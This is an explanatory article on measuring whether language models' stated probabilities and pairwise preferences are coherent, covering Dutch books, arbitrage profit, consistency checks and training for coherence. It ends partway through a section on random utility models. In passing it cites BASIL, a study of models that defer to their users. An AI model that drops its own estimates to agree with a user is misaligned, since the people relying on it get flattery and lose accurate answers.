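# Testing language models for rationality and consistent decisions, and how far the results can be reproduced

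## What it means for a language model to be rational or consistent

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People ask them how likely something is, which option is better and what to do, and researchers have begun to check whether the answers fit together as the theory of rational choice requires. Suppose a model gives an 80 percent chance of rain tomorrow in one conversation and a 30 percent chance of a dry day in another. Either number could be a sensible forecast, but together they are inconsistent because the two chances must add up to 100 percent.

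The standard behind such checks comes from decision theory, which studies how beliefs, desires and choices should fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls it "a minimal account of rationality" because it leaves aside which values are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable in a given situation. Everyday use of "rational" is much wider, and some tests of language models follow it. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored models on questionnaires about emotion regulation, on reasoning puzzles with correct answers, and on games such as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the rational score is the rate at which the model betrays its partner. Most of these items are scored one answer at a time, so a high total is weak evidence that a model's answers agree with each other. Coherence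 is a narrower property. A set of answers is coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution or one preference ordering.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A prompt is the text that a user or program sends to a model. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply ends. Chat assistants work the same way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that the developer formats the conversation as a dialogue and has the model write the assistant's next turn.

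If a tester asks a language model a hundred times whether it prefers A or B, the model may pick A seventy times. Each reply is a sample from a distribution of answers. The tester therefore has to decide what counts as the model's answer (one reply, the majority of many, or an average) before checking whether its answers are consistent with each other.

Temperature sets how randomly a language model draws each token. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the probability of drawing that token is proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If tokens A and B have probabilities of 70 and 30 percent at *T* = 1, these become about 84 and 16 percent at *T* = 0.5. When *T* is close to zero, the model draws the most likely token nearly every time. A finding that a model prefers A 70 percent of the time is therefore hard to interpret without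 the temperature.

Many recent models also have a setting that controls how much reasoning they do before they answer. This reasoning consists of extra tokens, usually hidden from the user. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", but not every model accepts every level (GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none"), and the default varies by model.

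Testers do not fully control these conditions. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave fifteen models identical prompts and left each on its provider's default reasoning setting. They set the temperature to 1 where they could, but the providers they used for the GPT-5.6 and Claude models did not accept a temperature setting.

### Probabilities, preferences and choices

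Researchers apply the idea of coherence to three kinds of output. A stated probability is the model's answer to a question such as "How likely is rain tomorrow?" A preference is its ranking of one option against another, such as a dry walk without an umbrella against a dry walk with one. A choice is an action the model takes or recommends, such as carrying the umbrella. In this research, saying that a model "prefers" an option means only that the model picks it, whether or not the model wants anything.

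Expected utility theory connects probabilities, preferences and choices. A utility is a number for how good the chooser considers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an action as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of rain, and carrying an umbrella has a utility of 8 whatever the weather, walking without it on a dry day 10, and getting soaked 0. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so the theory recommends carrying it. If a model gave those probabilities and utilities but still advised leaving the umbrella at home, the fault would be in how it combined them, not in the probabilities or utilities themselves. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026)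 therefore treats this step as a separate thing to test.

### Coherence, accuracy, repeatability and good values

Coherence, correctness, stability and decent goals are separate properties, and a language model can have some of them without the others. A coherence result is easily misread as showing whether a model has the other three.

Accuracy is closeness to what actually happens. Andrews and Sarkar illustrate coherence without accuracy with a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. The forecasts are terrible, but they are perfectly consistent with each other because the forecaster gives probability 1 to everything that follows from that outcome and 0 to everything that conflicts with it.

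An incoherent forecaster can also be more accurate than a coherent one. If it rains after the model in the opening example has given 80 percent to rain and 30 percent to a dry day, its squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09. A coherent forecaster who gave 50 percent to each has squared errors of 0.25 and 0.25. Coherence and accuracy are still connected. If the incoherent model had said 75 and 25 percent instead, its total squared error would have been slightly smaller whether it rained (0.125 against 0.13) or not (1.125 against 1.13). Across fifteen models, Andrews and Sarkar found that the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, their measure of incoherence varied about a hundredfold between models, while the average squared error ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A coherence score can therefore distinguish models with nearly equal accuracy, but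 a large gap in coherence need not mean a large gap in accuracy.

A model is repeatable if it gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question in the same way. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights anyone can download, fourteen related questions about a stock's next-day return, and ran the set five times. In 95 percent of cases the answer was identical all five times. The probabilities were still incoherent, with much the same inconsistent numbers in every run. A model can also be coherent without being repeatable. It might give 60 and 40 percent for rain and no rain in one run, then 70 and 30 in the next. Each pair adds up to 100 percent, but a tester who combined the 60 from the first run with the 30 from the second would get 90 percent, an incoherence caused entirely by random sampling. Because so few answers changed between runs in Andrews and Sarkar's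 experiment, sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the incoherence they found.

A model can be consistent without having good values. One that always preferred the outcome that harmed more people would have a consistent preference ordering. A model can also be inconsistent even when a well-meaning donor could defend each of its choices. For example, it might pick bed nets over vaccines, vaccines over clean water, and clean water over bed nets, but no single ranking fits all three choices.

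### Why researchers test coherence

Coherence guarantees neither truth nor decency, but one traditional reason to measure it is that incoherent answers can be exploited. Someone who prices bets by the opening example will pay 0.80 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains and 0.30 for a ticket worth 1 if it does not. Together the tickets cost 1.10 and always pay exactly 1. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. Circular preferences can be exploited in a similar way, because someone who will pay a small fee for each swap to a preferred option can end up with the original option and less money.

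This argument is strongest for a system that trades or bargains on someone's behalf. Nobody can actually bet against the forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar collected, and they present their "profits" as a measure of how incoherent the forecasts are. On this reading, the size of the possible loss measures how far the forecasts are from any consistent view, even if nobody exploits them.

The more practical reason to test coherence is that it can be checked even when no one knows the correct answer. Andrews and Sarkar asked for probabilities about a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years after dates in late 2025. No one can grade those forecasts yet, but they could compute the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee against them. It averaged 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 for the three horizons, where zero would mean coherence. For many preferences, such as whether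 bed nets are better than vaccines, there may never be an agreed answer, but anyone can check whether a set of rankings contains a circle.

### Representation theorems and tests without an answer key

The mathematics for this comes from representation theorems. A representation theorem is a proof that behaviour satisfies certain rules, the axioms, if and only if some probability measure, some utility function, or a pair of both fits it. ("Representation" here has nothing to do with the internal representations that machine-learning researchers study inside a model.)

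In a simple case, with a finite list of options and a strict preference between every two of them, the preferences satisfy the axiom of transitivity exactly when a utility function fits them. Transitivity means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A utility function fits if it always gives the preferred option the higher number. If such a function exists and A's number is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's, so transitivity holds. Conversely, if transitivity holds, each option can be given a score equal to the number of other options it is preferred to. If A is preferred to B, then A is also preferred to everything B is preferred to. A's score counts all of those options and B as well, so it is higher than B's. The scores are therefore a utility function that fits every preference on the list, and constructing them requires no assumption about what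 the chooser ought to like.

Philosophers and economists have long used theorems of this type to argue that people should maximise expected utility. Andrews, an economist, proposes using them to evaluate AI systems. A tester generates artificial problems, collects the model's responses, and computes how far the responses are from satisfying the axioms. Because the tester builds the problems, the tester knows in advance how they relate to each other, for example which events are mutually exclusive. The test therefore doesn't need labels, meaning records of the right answer from outside the test, such as outcomes or human ratings.

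Andrews's stronger claim rests on one direction of the theorem, which says that if behaviour satisfies the axioms, some probability measure or utility function fits it. Many tests check only a few selected properties, so a model can pass them and still be incoherent. For example, a model might give 50 percent to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes and 50 percent to the failure of each. Each outcome and its opposite add up to 100 percent, so a test that checks only those sums finds no error, even though the probabilities of the three outcomes add up to 150 percent. A test that computes whether any probability distribution fits all the answers will catch this. If one does fit, no further test of the same answers can show that the model is incoherent.

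The guarantee covers only the answers collected, so a model that passes on ten questions may fail on twenty. Classical theorems, such as the one Leonard Savage published in 1954, concern preferences over every conceivable comparison, which no experiment can collect. Andrews instead relies on results for finite data: Bruno de Finetti's for probabilities, Sydney Afriat's for purchases from a budget, and Federico Echenique and Kota Saito's for choices that involve both beliefs and preferences. Adding questions to a set can raise Andrews and Sarkar's measure of incoherence but never lower it, so scores from question sets of different sizes can't be compared directly.

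Andrews states that a perfect score would not make a model's goals good. The model would act on a well-defined set of beliefs and a well-defined utility function, but "both could be terrible". Andrews therefore wants these measures to be used alongside other methods of evaluation and training. Not every violation is a defect. Full expected utility theory rules out ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which some people would welcome in a system that faces real uncertainty. A tester has to choose which axioms to impose and justify that choice. Andrews acknowledges in a footnote that some critics doubt that rational choice theory is the right foundation for judging language models.

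### Whether there is one agent to test

All these theorems concern the answers of a single decision-maker, and it is not obvious that a language model is one. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) note in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that a model will state that the Earth orbits the Sun but assert the opposite when it plays Aristotle. It would be silly to call that pair of answers irrational. According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns to simulate many characters, including the helpful assistant that users meet. Beliefs and goals then belong more naturally to the character than to the model, although Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. If they are right, a tester who pools answers from different characters may be measuring the coherence of a group rather than of a single decision-maker.

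Andrews replies that testers should give the model one role for each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, and require coherence only within the batch. Andrews and Sarkar did this by opening every query with the same instruction, telling the model that it was a probabilistic forecaster. They still found incoherence, so a change of assigned role cannot explain it.

I think this answers the Aristotle case and leaves some of the wider worry standing.

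A model given the same instruction may take on a different character in each session. When Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen questions into a single prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to zero, which suggests that the model can produce a consistent set of numbers when it handles the questions together but not keep to one across separate conversations. Consistency can also depend on the role a model is given. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which expert personas, such as "economist", made models' budget choices markedly less consistent.

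A model playing a role may give answers that differ from what it internally treats as true. Sturgeon and colleagues studied this with probes, tools that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. They found that prompting a model to play a character changed what it said but had little effect on the probe results, while some kinds of further training changed both. A test based only on the answers cannot distinguish these cases, so Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. Testing the responses is often enough for someone who relies on them. Andrews and Sarkar put each question in a fresh session because ordinary users' questions arrive that way too, and a person who plans around two incompatible forecasts has the same problem whether one character or two produced them.

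## Whether stated probabilities fit together

The probabilities a forecaster gives to a finite list of events can be treated as prices. At each price, the forecaster must be willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a single probability distribution fits the whole list if and only if these prices allow no Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. A tester can therefore check whether a model's forecasts fit together by looking for such a set of bets.

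### The arbitrage profit

The theorem sorts forecasts into coherent and incoherent, so a tiny slip and a wild contradiction both simply fail. To tell them apart, Andrews and Sarkar compute how much the bettor can be sure of winning. Suppose that *n* events distinguish *m* possible outcomes. Let *M<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it does not. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the model's probability for event *i*, and *b<sub>i</sub>* the bettor's stake on it, with a negative stake for a bet against. The arbitrage profit is then

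max<sub>*b*</sub> min<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *b<sub>i</sub>*(*M<sub>ij</sub>* − *p<sub>i</sub>*), subject to Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*b<sub>i</sub>*| ≤ 1.

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome *j*, the minimum is the profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest worst-case profit that any allowed stakes can give. Stakes are limited because a bettor with a sure profit could otherwise double it by doubling every bet. Maximising a number *t*, on condition that the profit is at least *t* in every outcome, gives the same answer and is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

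The arbitrage profit is also the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance means the largest difference on any one event. To see why, suppose an opponent tries to keep the bettor's profit down by choosing a probability distribution over the outcomes. Choosing a distribution instead of a single outcome gives the opponent no extra power, since an average of profits is never below the smallest of them. If the distribution gives event *i* the probability *q<sub>i</sub>*, the bettor's expected profit is Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *b<sub>i</sub>*(*q<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>i</sub>*). By the minimax theorem, the opponent can move first without changing the value of the game. The bettor's best reply is to put the whole stake on the event where *q<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>i</sub>* differ most, which earns exactly that difference. The opponent therefore picks the coherent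 forecast whose largest difference from the model's probabilities is smallest, and that difference is the arbitrage profit. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) traces this equivalence back to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002.

Given the earlier forecast of 80 percent for rain and 30 percent for a dry day, a bettor sells half a ticket on each outcome, collects 0.55 and pays out 0.50 whether or not it rains. The profit is 0.05, which is also the difference between each stated probability and its value in the nearest coherent forecast, 75 and 25 percent.

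Andrews and Sarkar give a less obvious case from their data. A model put the probability that a stock's return would fall in one range at 0.4000, in the adjoining range at 0.3833, and in the two ranges combined at 0.8167. The first two add up to only 0.7833. At those prices, a bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the separate ranges for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722. If the return lands in either range, the bettor receives a third and owes a third. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays out. Either way, the bettor keeps about 0.011. Raising both of the smaller probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the largest by the same amount would remove the contradiction.

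### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar defined events by dividing each stock's return on the next trading day by the standard deviation of its previous 60 daily returns, then splitting the scale into four ranges at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges can combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They drew 50 trading days between August and December 2025, with two stocks for each. They included the 60 past returns in the prompt but not the company's name, and asked about one event at a time. They collected 365,100 answers across all their experiments.

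GPT-OSS-120B had a mean arbitrage profit of 0.0021 over the 100 stock-days, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The model gave its answers to four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. The incoherence varied across stock-days, with a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of them and at least 0.01 on six.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the fifteen models. Its least coherent probability was typically a fifth of a percentage point from where a coherent forecast would put it. Mistral Small 3.2 did worst, with an average of 0.1994, which corresponds to a distance of about 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B, which dates from August 2025, was also more coherent than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model ran on its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking shows how the models behave as delivered and may not show what they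 can do with more reasoning.

Coherence separated the models more sharply than accuracy did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in arbitrage profit and only 32 in squared forecast error. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, part of which could come from memorisation. The training data of some newer models may have included the outcomes, and a model that had memorised them would be both accurate and coherent. Widespread memorisation looks unlikely, though, because no model's average squared error fell much below 0.2.

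Incoherence grew when the questions were more closely related. Adding events that linked two stocks, such as "stock A falls in the lowest range and stock B in the highest", raised the average profit by 0.0024. To hold the number of questions constant, Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight events, each with four about stock A alone and four about both stocks. In the linked version, the four joint events together made up one of stock A's ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the other version, the joint events were spread over different ranges, so no such sum applied. The profit was 0.00097 higher in the linked version, and a similar comparison across two days found a difference of 0.0021.

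### What the prompt does to coherence

Andrews and Sarkar then changed the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B while keeping the 14 events the same. Adding a table of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent. Telling the model to count those frequencies itself and then adjust them by judgement made the forecasts much less coherent. The model may have miscounted differently in different sessions or adjusted by different amounts, but the experiment did not distinguish between these explanations. Naming the company made the forecasts slightly less coherent, and adding a recent news headline made them much less so. Relevant information can evidently make a set of forecasts less consistent even if it improves individual ones.

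Irrelevant information reduced consistency more. The researchers added one of seven short notes from the person asking, and most of the notes raised the arbitrage profit significantly, in some cases about tenfold. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had an effect. The largest increases came from an optimistic note and from one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70 percent. The gut-feeling note accompanied every question in its test, so if it pulled the model towards 70 percent for both an event and its opposite, the two probabilities would add up to more than 100 percent.

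Asking related questions in the same prompt, such as those about an event and its opposite, lowered the profit, but pairing events with little logical connection raised it. Only the prompt with all 14 events brought the profit close to zero.

Averaging the five passes before computing the profit can never increase the profit, and here it reduced it only modestly because 95 percent of the answers were identical. All the prompt experiments used this one model and one kind of forecast, so the size of each effect may differ for other models or kinds of forecast.

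### Testing chosen rules instead

The linear program needs a list of every possible outcome. Four return ranges give only four, but twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions give more than a million. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large set of questions. Checking small groups of questions, each against a rule it should satisfy, stays quick even when there are many groups.

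Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing whether a model's answers are consistent when people cannot grade them. If a model gives a football team a 50 percent chance of winning a tournament, it should give the team at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, although the check cannot show which. Fluri and colleagues scored violations from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. On questions paired with their negations, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations 53 percent of the time and GPT-4 had them 11 percent of the time. GPT-4 improved much less on the more complicated Bayes' rule, which relates the probabilities of A, of B, and of each given the other, where the figures were 69 and 59 percent. Randomness was again a minor factor. When the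 researchers repeated identical questions, they found that it accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they had seen with paraphrases.

Each of those checks had its own formula, so scores on different checks were hard to compare. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the list to ten checks and scored them all the same way. They imagine a market that opens at the model's probabilities. A trader who moves a probability from *p* to *p′* earns log *p′* − log *p* if the event happens and log(1 − *p′*) − log(1 − *p*) if it does not. The violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee by choosing new probabilities for the whole group of questions.

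This market measure differs from Andrews and Sarkar's mainly when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 for an event and its opposite add up to 1.10, while 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 for both pairs. The market measure is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, because the second pair implies both an 11 percent and a 1 percent chance of the same event, which are very different odds. Paleka and colleagues count a group as failing at 0.01, roughly the level of the first pair.

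They generated the groups of questions automatically from prediction-market questions and news articles, and asked each forecaster every question separately. The table lists half of their checks and how often o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed each one on market questions. The last two columns show how closely violations tracked squared forecast error across the forecasters they tested.

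| Check | What must hold | o1-mini failures | Correlation with error, market questions | Correlation with error, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
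| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Consistency on the conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Consistency on the negation check went with higher accuracy on one set and lower accuracy on the other. Whether consistency predicts accuracy therefore depends on the check as well as the questions. Paleka and colleagues also warn that they tested few forecasters and that stronger models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

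### Questions that never resolve

Many philosophical questions, unlike forecasts, will never be settled by events. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for such questions called ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains). The test collects probabilities or preference orderings on conceptual issues from separate instances of a model and checks whether they are consistent with one another. One type of constraint requires the probability of A to be at least as high as the probability of A and B together.

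ACCoRD contains nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types. Models wrote them and an automated pipeline screened them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only these count towards the combined index. The hand-checking matters because a mistaken constraint would make a consistent model look inconsistent. It can be hard to tell whether one claim in a conceptual argument follows from another, whereas with the four return ranges, the relations between events follow from how the ranges are defined.

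On ACCoRD's scale, 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to perfect consistency. In August 2026 the best models still scored well below 100, even at maximum reasoning effort, so low default reasoning settings do not fully explain why models contradict themselves across sessions.

### From incoherent answers to untrustworthy reasoning

Cooper and colleagues conclude from such failures that people should not by default trust a model's reasoning about a set of questions if it answers them inconsistently. They also treat general inconsistency as a sign of weak conceptual reasoning.

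Part of this follows from mathematics. As with the rain forecast, any incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative with a smaller total squared error in every possible outcome. But how serious a violation is depends on its size, and the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. In the stock example, where the gap was 0.0334, the improvement is about 0.0004 in total across the three events, while a typical squared error in that study was about 0.2 for a single event.

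A system can also contradict itself even if it is very strong overall. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, on positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board does not change the correct evaluation. The program's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, shifted by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent of the positions. In each of those cases, its evaluation of at least one version of the board was off by more than 0.125.

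It is harder to infer a language model's reasoning from its answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for probabilities about future events, such as a film's review score exceeding a threshold. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they could construct Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked all the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. They conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't keep the same beliefs from one chat to the next.

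Their second experiment supports the first half of that conclusion. They invented classes of proteins and laboratory tests, gave models the exact probability of each test result for each class, and asked for updated probabilities as results came in. Bayes' rule gives the right answer, and Gemma-4-31B came very close to it throughout with reasoning switched on. In this mode, models set up Bayes' rule correctly but sometimes made arithmetic mistakes. Gemma's contradictions across chats would have been a poor predictor of how well it reasoned within a single chat.

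However, consistency within a chat is limited evidence, because a model with access to its earlier answers can make later ones fit them. If its first number is a bad guess, the rest may be consistent with that guess. Incoherence across chats is therefore a strong reason not to combine numbers from different chats, but a weaker reason to reject an argument that a model works through in a single chat.

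Paleka and colleagues tested whether making forecasts more coherent also makes them more accurate. Their procedure, ArbitrageForecaster, asks a model several related questions, finds the consistent probabilities that a trader exploiting the inconsistencies would move to, and returns those instead of the original answer. With GPT-4o-mini, it improved consistency on the rules it enforced, but it did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules. The correlation between coherence and accuracy may therefore come from a shared cause, such as general ability. Cooper and colleagues' inference remains reasonable as a default when comparing models. For conceptual questions, though, nobody can measure the correlation, because there are no outcomes to check the answers against.

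### Whether the numbers are beliefs

There would be a different reason to distrust the stated numbers if they were not the model's beliefs. There is more than one way to estimate those beliefs. A tester can ask the model to write down a probability, or can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability that the model gives to "yes" as its next token. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used both methods with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with its reasoning switched off. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies, and asked whether a given label was right and, separately, whether it was not.

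The probabilities a model gives to a statement and to its negation should add up to 1. The sum was off by 0.293 on average with token probabilities and by 0.122 with written ones. The token probabilities usually added up to less than 1, and the written ones to slightly more. In 196 of 480 pairs, the token probabilities made "no" the likelier answer for both the statement and its negation. A coherence score therefore applies only to a model questioned in a particular way. *Beyond Calibration* gives no reason to regard either set of probabilities as the model's real opinion.

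Researchers differ on whether to treat a model's probabilities as its internal beliefs. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats a model's predictive distribution as direct access to those beliefs, and builds on a test of whether they drift. A consistent Bayesian learner that generates data from its own predictions and then learns from that data should, on average, end up with the forecast it started with. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that defer to their users, uses "beliefs" only as a name for the probabilities a model gives when asked, and assumes nothing about its internal states.

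Incoherence alone does not show that a model lacks beliefs. People sincerely hold inconsistent beliefs, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) allows that models may do the same, treating whether stated probabilities guide actions as a separate test. But there is a reason to expect language models in particular to give different probabilities in different settings. Dragonevskiy considers a model trained on the writings of two authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it, each with a recognisable style. Suppose 80 percent of the text in the first style comes from the believer, and 80 percent of the text in the second comes from the denier. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80 percent after a prompt in the first style and 20 percent after one in the second.

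Both numbers are correct as predictions about text, since style is evidence about who is writing. They conflict only when a user treats them as the model's view of the claim, because the way a user phrases a question is not evidence about whether the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not remove the conflict, because ordinary training never compares answers to the same question across settings. The two-author case shows that a model could contradict itself across prompts even if it has learned correctly, but the case is a simplification, and nobody has shown that it explains the effect of the coffee note.

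### What training has done

Training models to forecast well has improved their coherence a little. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on about 54,000 forecasting questions, rewarding it for accuracy but not for consistency. On the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues, the average violation fell by 15 percent. Violations of the conjunction rule fell by 75 percent, but violations of the negation rule rose by 46 percent.

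Making a model more consistent on one rule has often not made it more consistent on others. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both, strong violations fell from 11 to 3 percent on negation, but rose from 12.5 to 17 percent on paraphrases and from 59 to 69 percent on Bayes' rule.

A model built to output probabilities does somewhat better. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial system that returns a probability instead of text. Its developer, TypeSafe, says it trained Jev for calibrated decisions. (A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time.) The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about half the error of Qwen's written probabilities. This error was still about five times what variation between repeated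 calls to Jev could explain, and Jev's probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of Jev's advantage comes from its training.

Andrews has proposed training models directly to reduce the arbitrage profit, and Dragonevskiy has tried a version of this on small models. In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was penalized by the amount a bettor could make from its answers to a statement and its negation, or to the same question in two formats. The median profit on new negation pairs fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but half of the training runs failed. Some models gave 50 percent to everything, which is consistent but uninformative. Others became extremely confident in sets of answers that agreed with each other but bore little relation to the truth.

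Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for squared error on statements whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the median profit on negation fell to 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for models trained only to answer factual questions. Accuracy on new facts was about the same in both groups, at 85 and 83 percent. The penalty alone lowered the negation figure to 0.118, but on questions asked in two formats only the bettor helped. Coherence also improved on transitivity, a three-statement pattern that the training had not covered. The results were less stable with a model of seven billion parameters. Profit on negation fell to zero, but one of four runs ended close to chance on factual questions.

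In Dragonevskiy's measurements before this training, Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no incoherence on most of the patterns tested, but nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. A model that always answers 0 or 1 easily passes many of these checks. A falling arbitrage profit can therefore mean either that a model's uncertain answers have become more consistent or that it has stopped expressing uncertainty.

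## Whether preferences between pairs of options form one ordering

Researchers test preferences much as they test probabilities. They ask a model about two options at a time, in separate sessions, and check whether one ranking fits all the answers. Much of the recent work responds to *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that larger models have more consistent preferences and that these preferences amount to values.

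### Forced choices and cycles

Mazeika and colleagues put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In each prompt, they showed the model two of them, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with one letter. This is a forced choice, because the model has no way to call a tie or decline.

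Completeness, one of the two axioms a ranking needs, means that for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Forced choices cannot really test this, since they produce an answer for every pair. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy, meaning how reliably a model picks the same outcome when the question is repeated and the options swap places. They found that larger models were more decisive. The proxy is loose, because a model that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences but would score badly.

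The other axiom, transitivity, is easier to test. A preference cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, violates it. Let *p*<sub>AB</sub> be the probability that the model picks A over B. If the three answers are independent, the probability of a cycle is

*p*<sub>AB</sub> *p*<sub>BC</sub> *p*<sub>CA</sub> + *p*<sub>BA</sub> *p*<sub>CB</sub> *p*<sub>AC</sub>.

A model that chooses between options at random with equal odds produces cycles in 25 percent of triples. If a model instead ranks A above B above C and follows that ranking with probability *p* on each pair, the chance of a cycle is *p*(1 − *p*). A model that follows its ranking 90 percent of the time therefore produces cycles in 9 percent of triples, and it would have to follow the ranking about 99 percent of the time to get below 1 percent. A low rate thus reflects decisive choices as well as a consistent ranking, though how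 much of each depends on whether the tester counts single answers or the majority answer from repeated trials.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the probability of a cycle fell steeply as models grew, to below 1 percent in the largest. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) recorded higher rates when models judged which of two long answers to a question was better, at 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. The two studies count cycles differently, but they also use different kinds of options. Mazeika and colleagues included options that differ greatly in value, such as curing a sick child and receiving a parrot, while two competent answers may be almost equally good.

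A cycle rate needs a baseline from the same set of comparisons. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, uses the rate that coin flips would produce and the rate that a model with one noisy ranking would produce. A model can easily produce fewer cycles than coin flips would. The second baseline is more informative, because a cycle rate above it would be evidence against a single ranking.

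### Models with one score per option

That second baseline comes from a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed score plus independent noise, and the chooser picks the option with the higher total. The two standard versions assume different noise distributions.

In Thurstone's version the noise is normal. If option *x* has mean utility *μ<sub>x</sub>* and standard deviation *σ<sub>x</sub>*, then

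P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, the model picks *x* about 92 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry version has one score *θ* per option and no separate variances:

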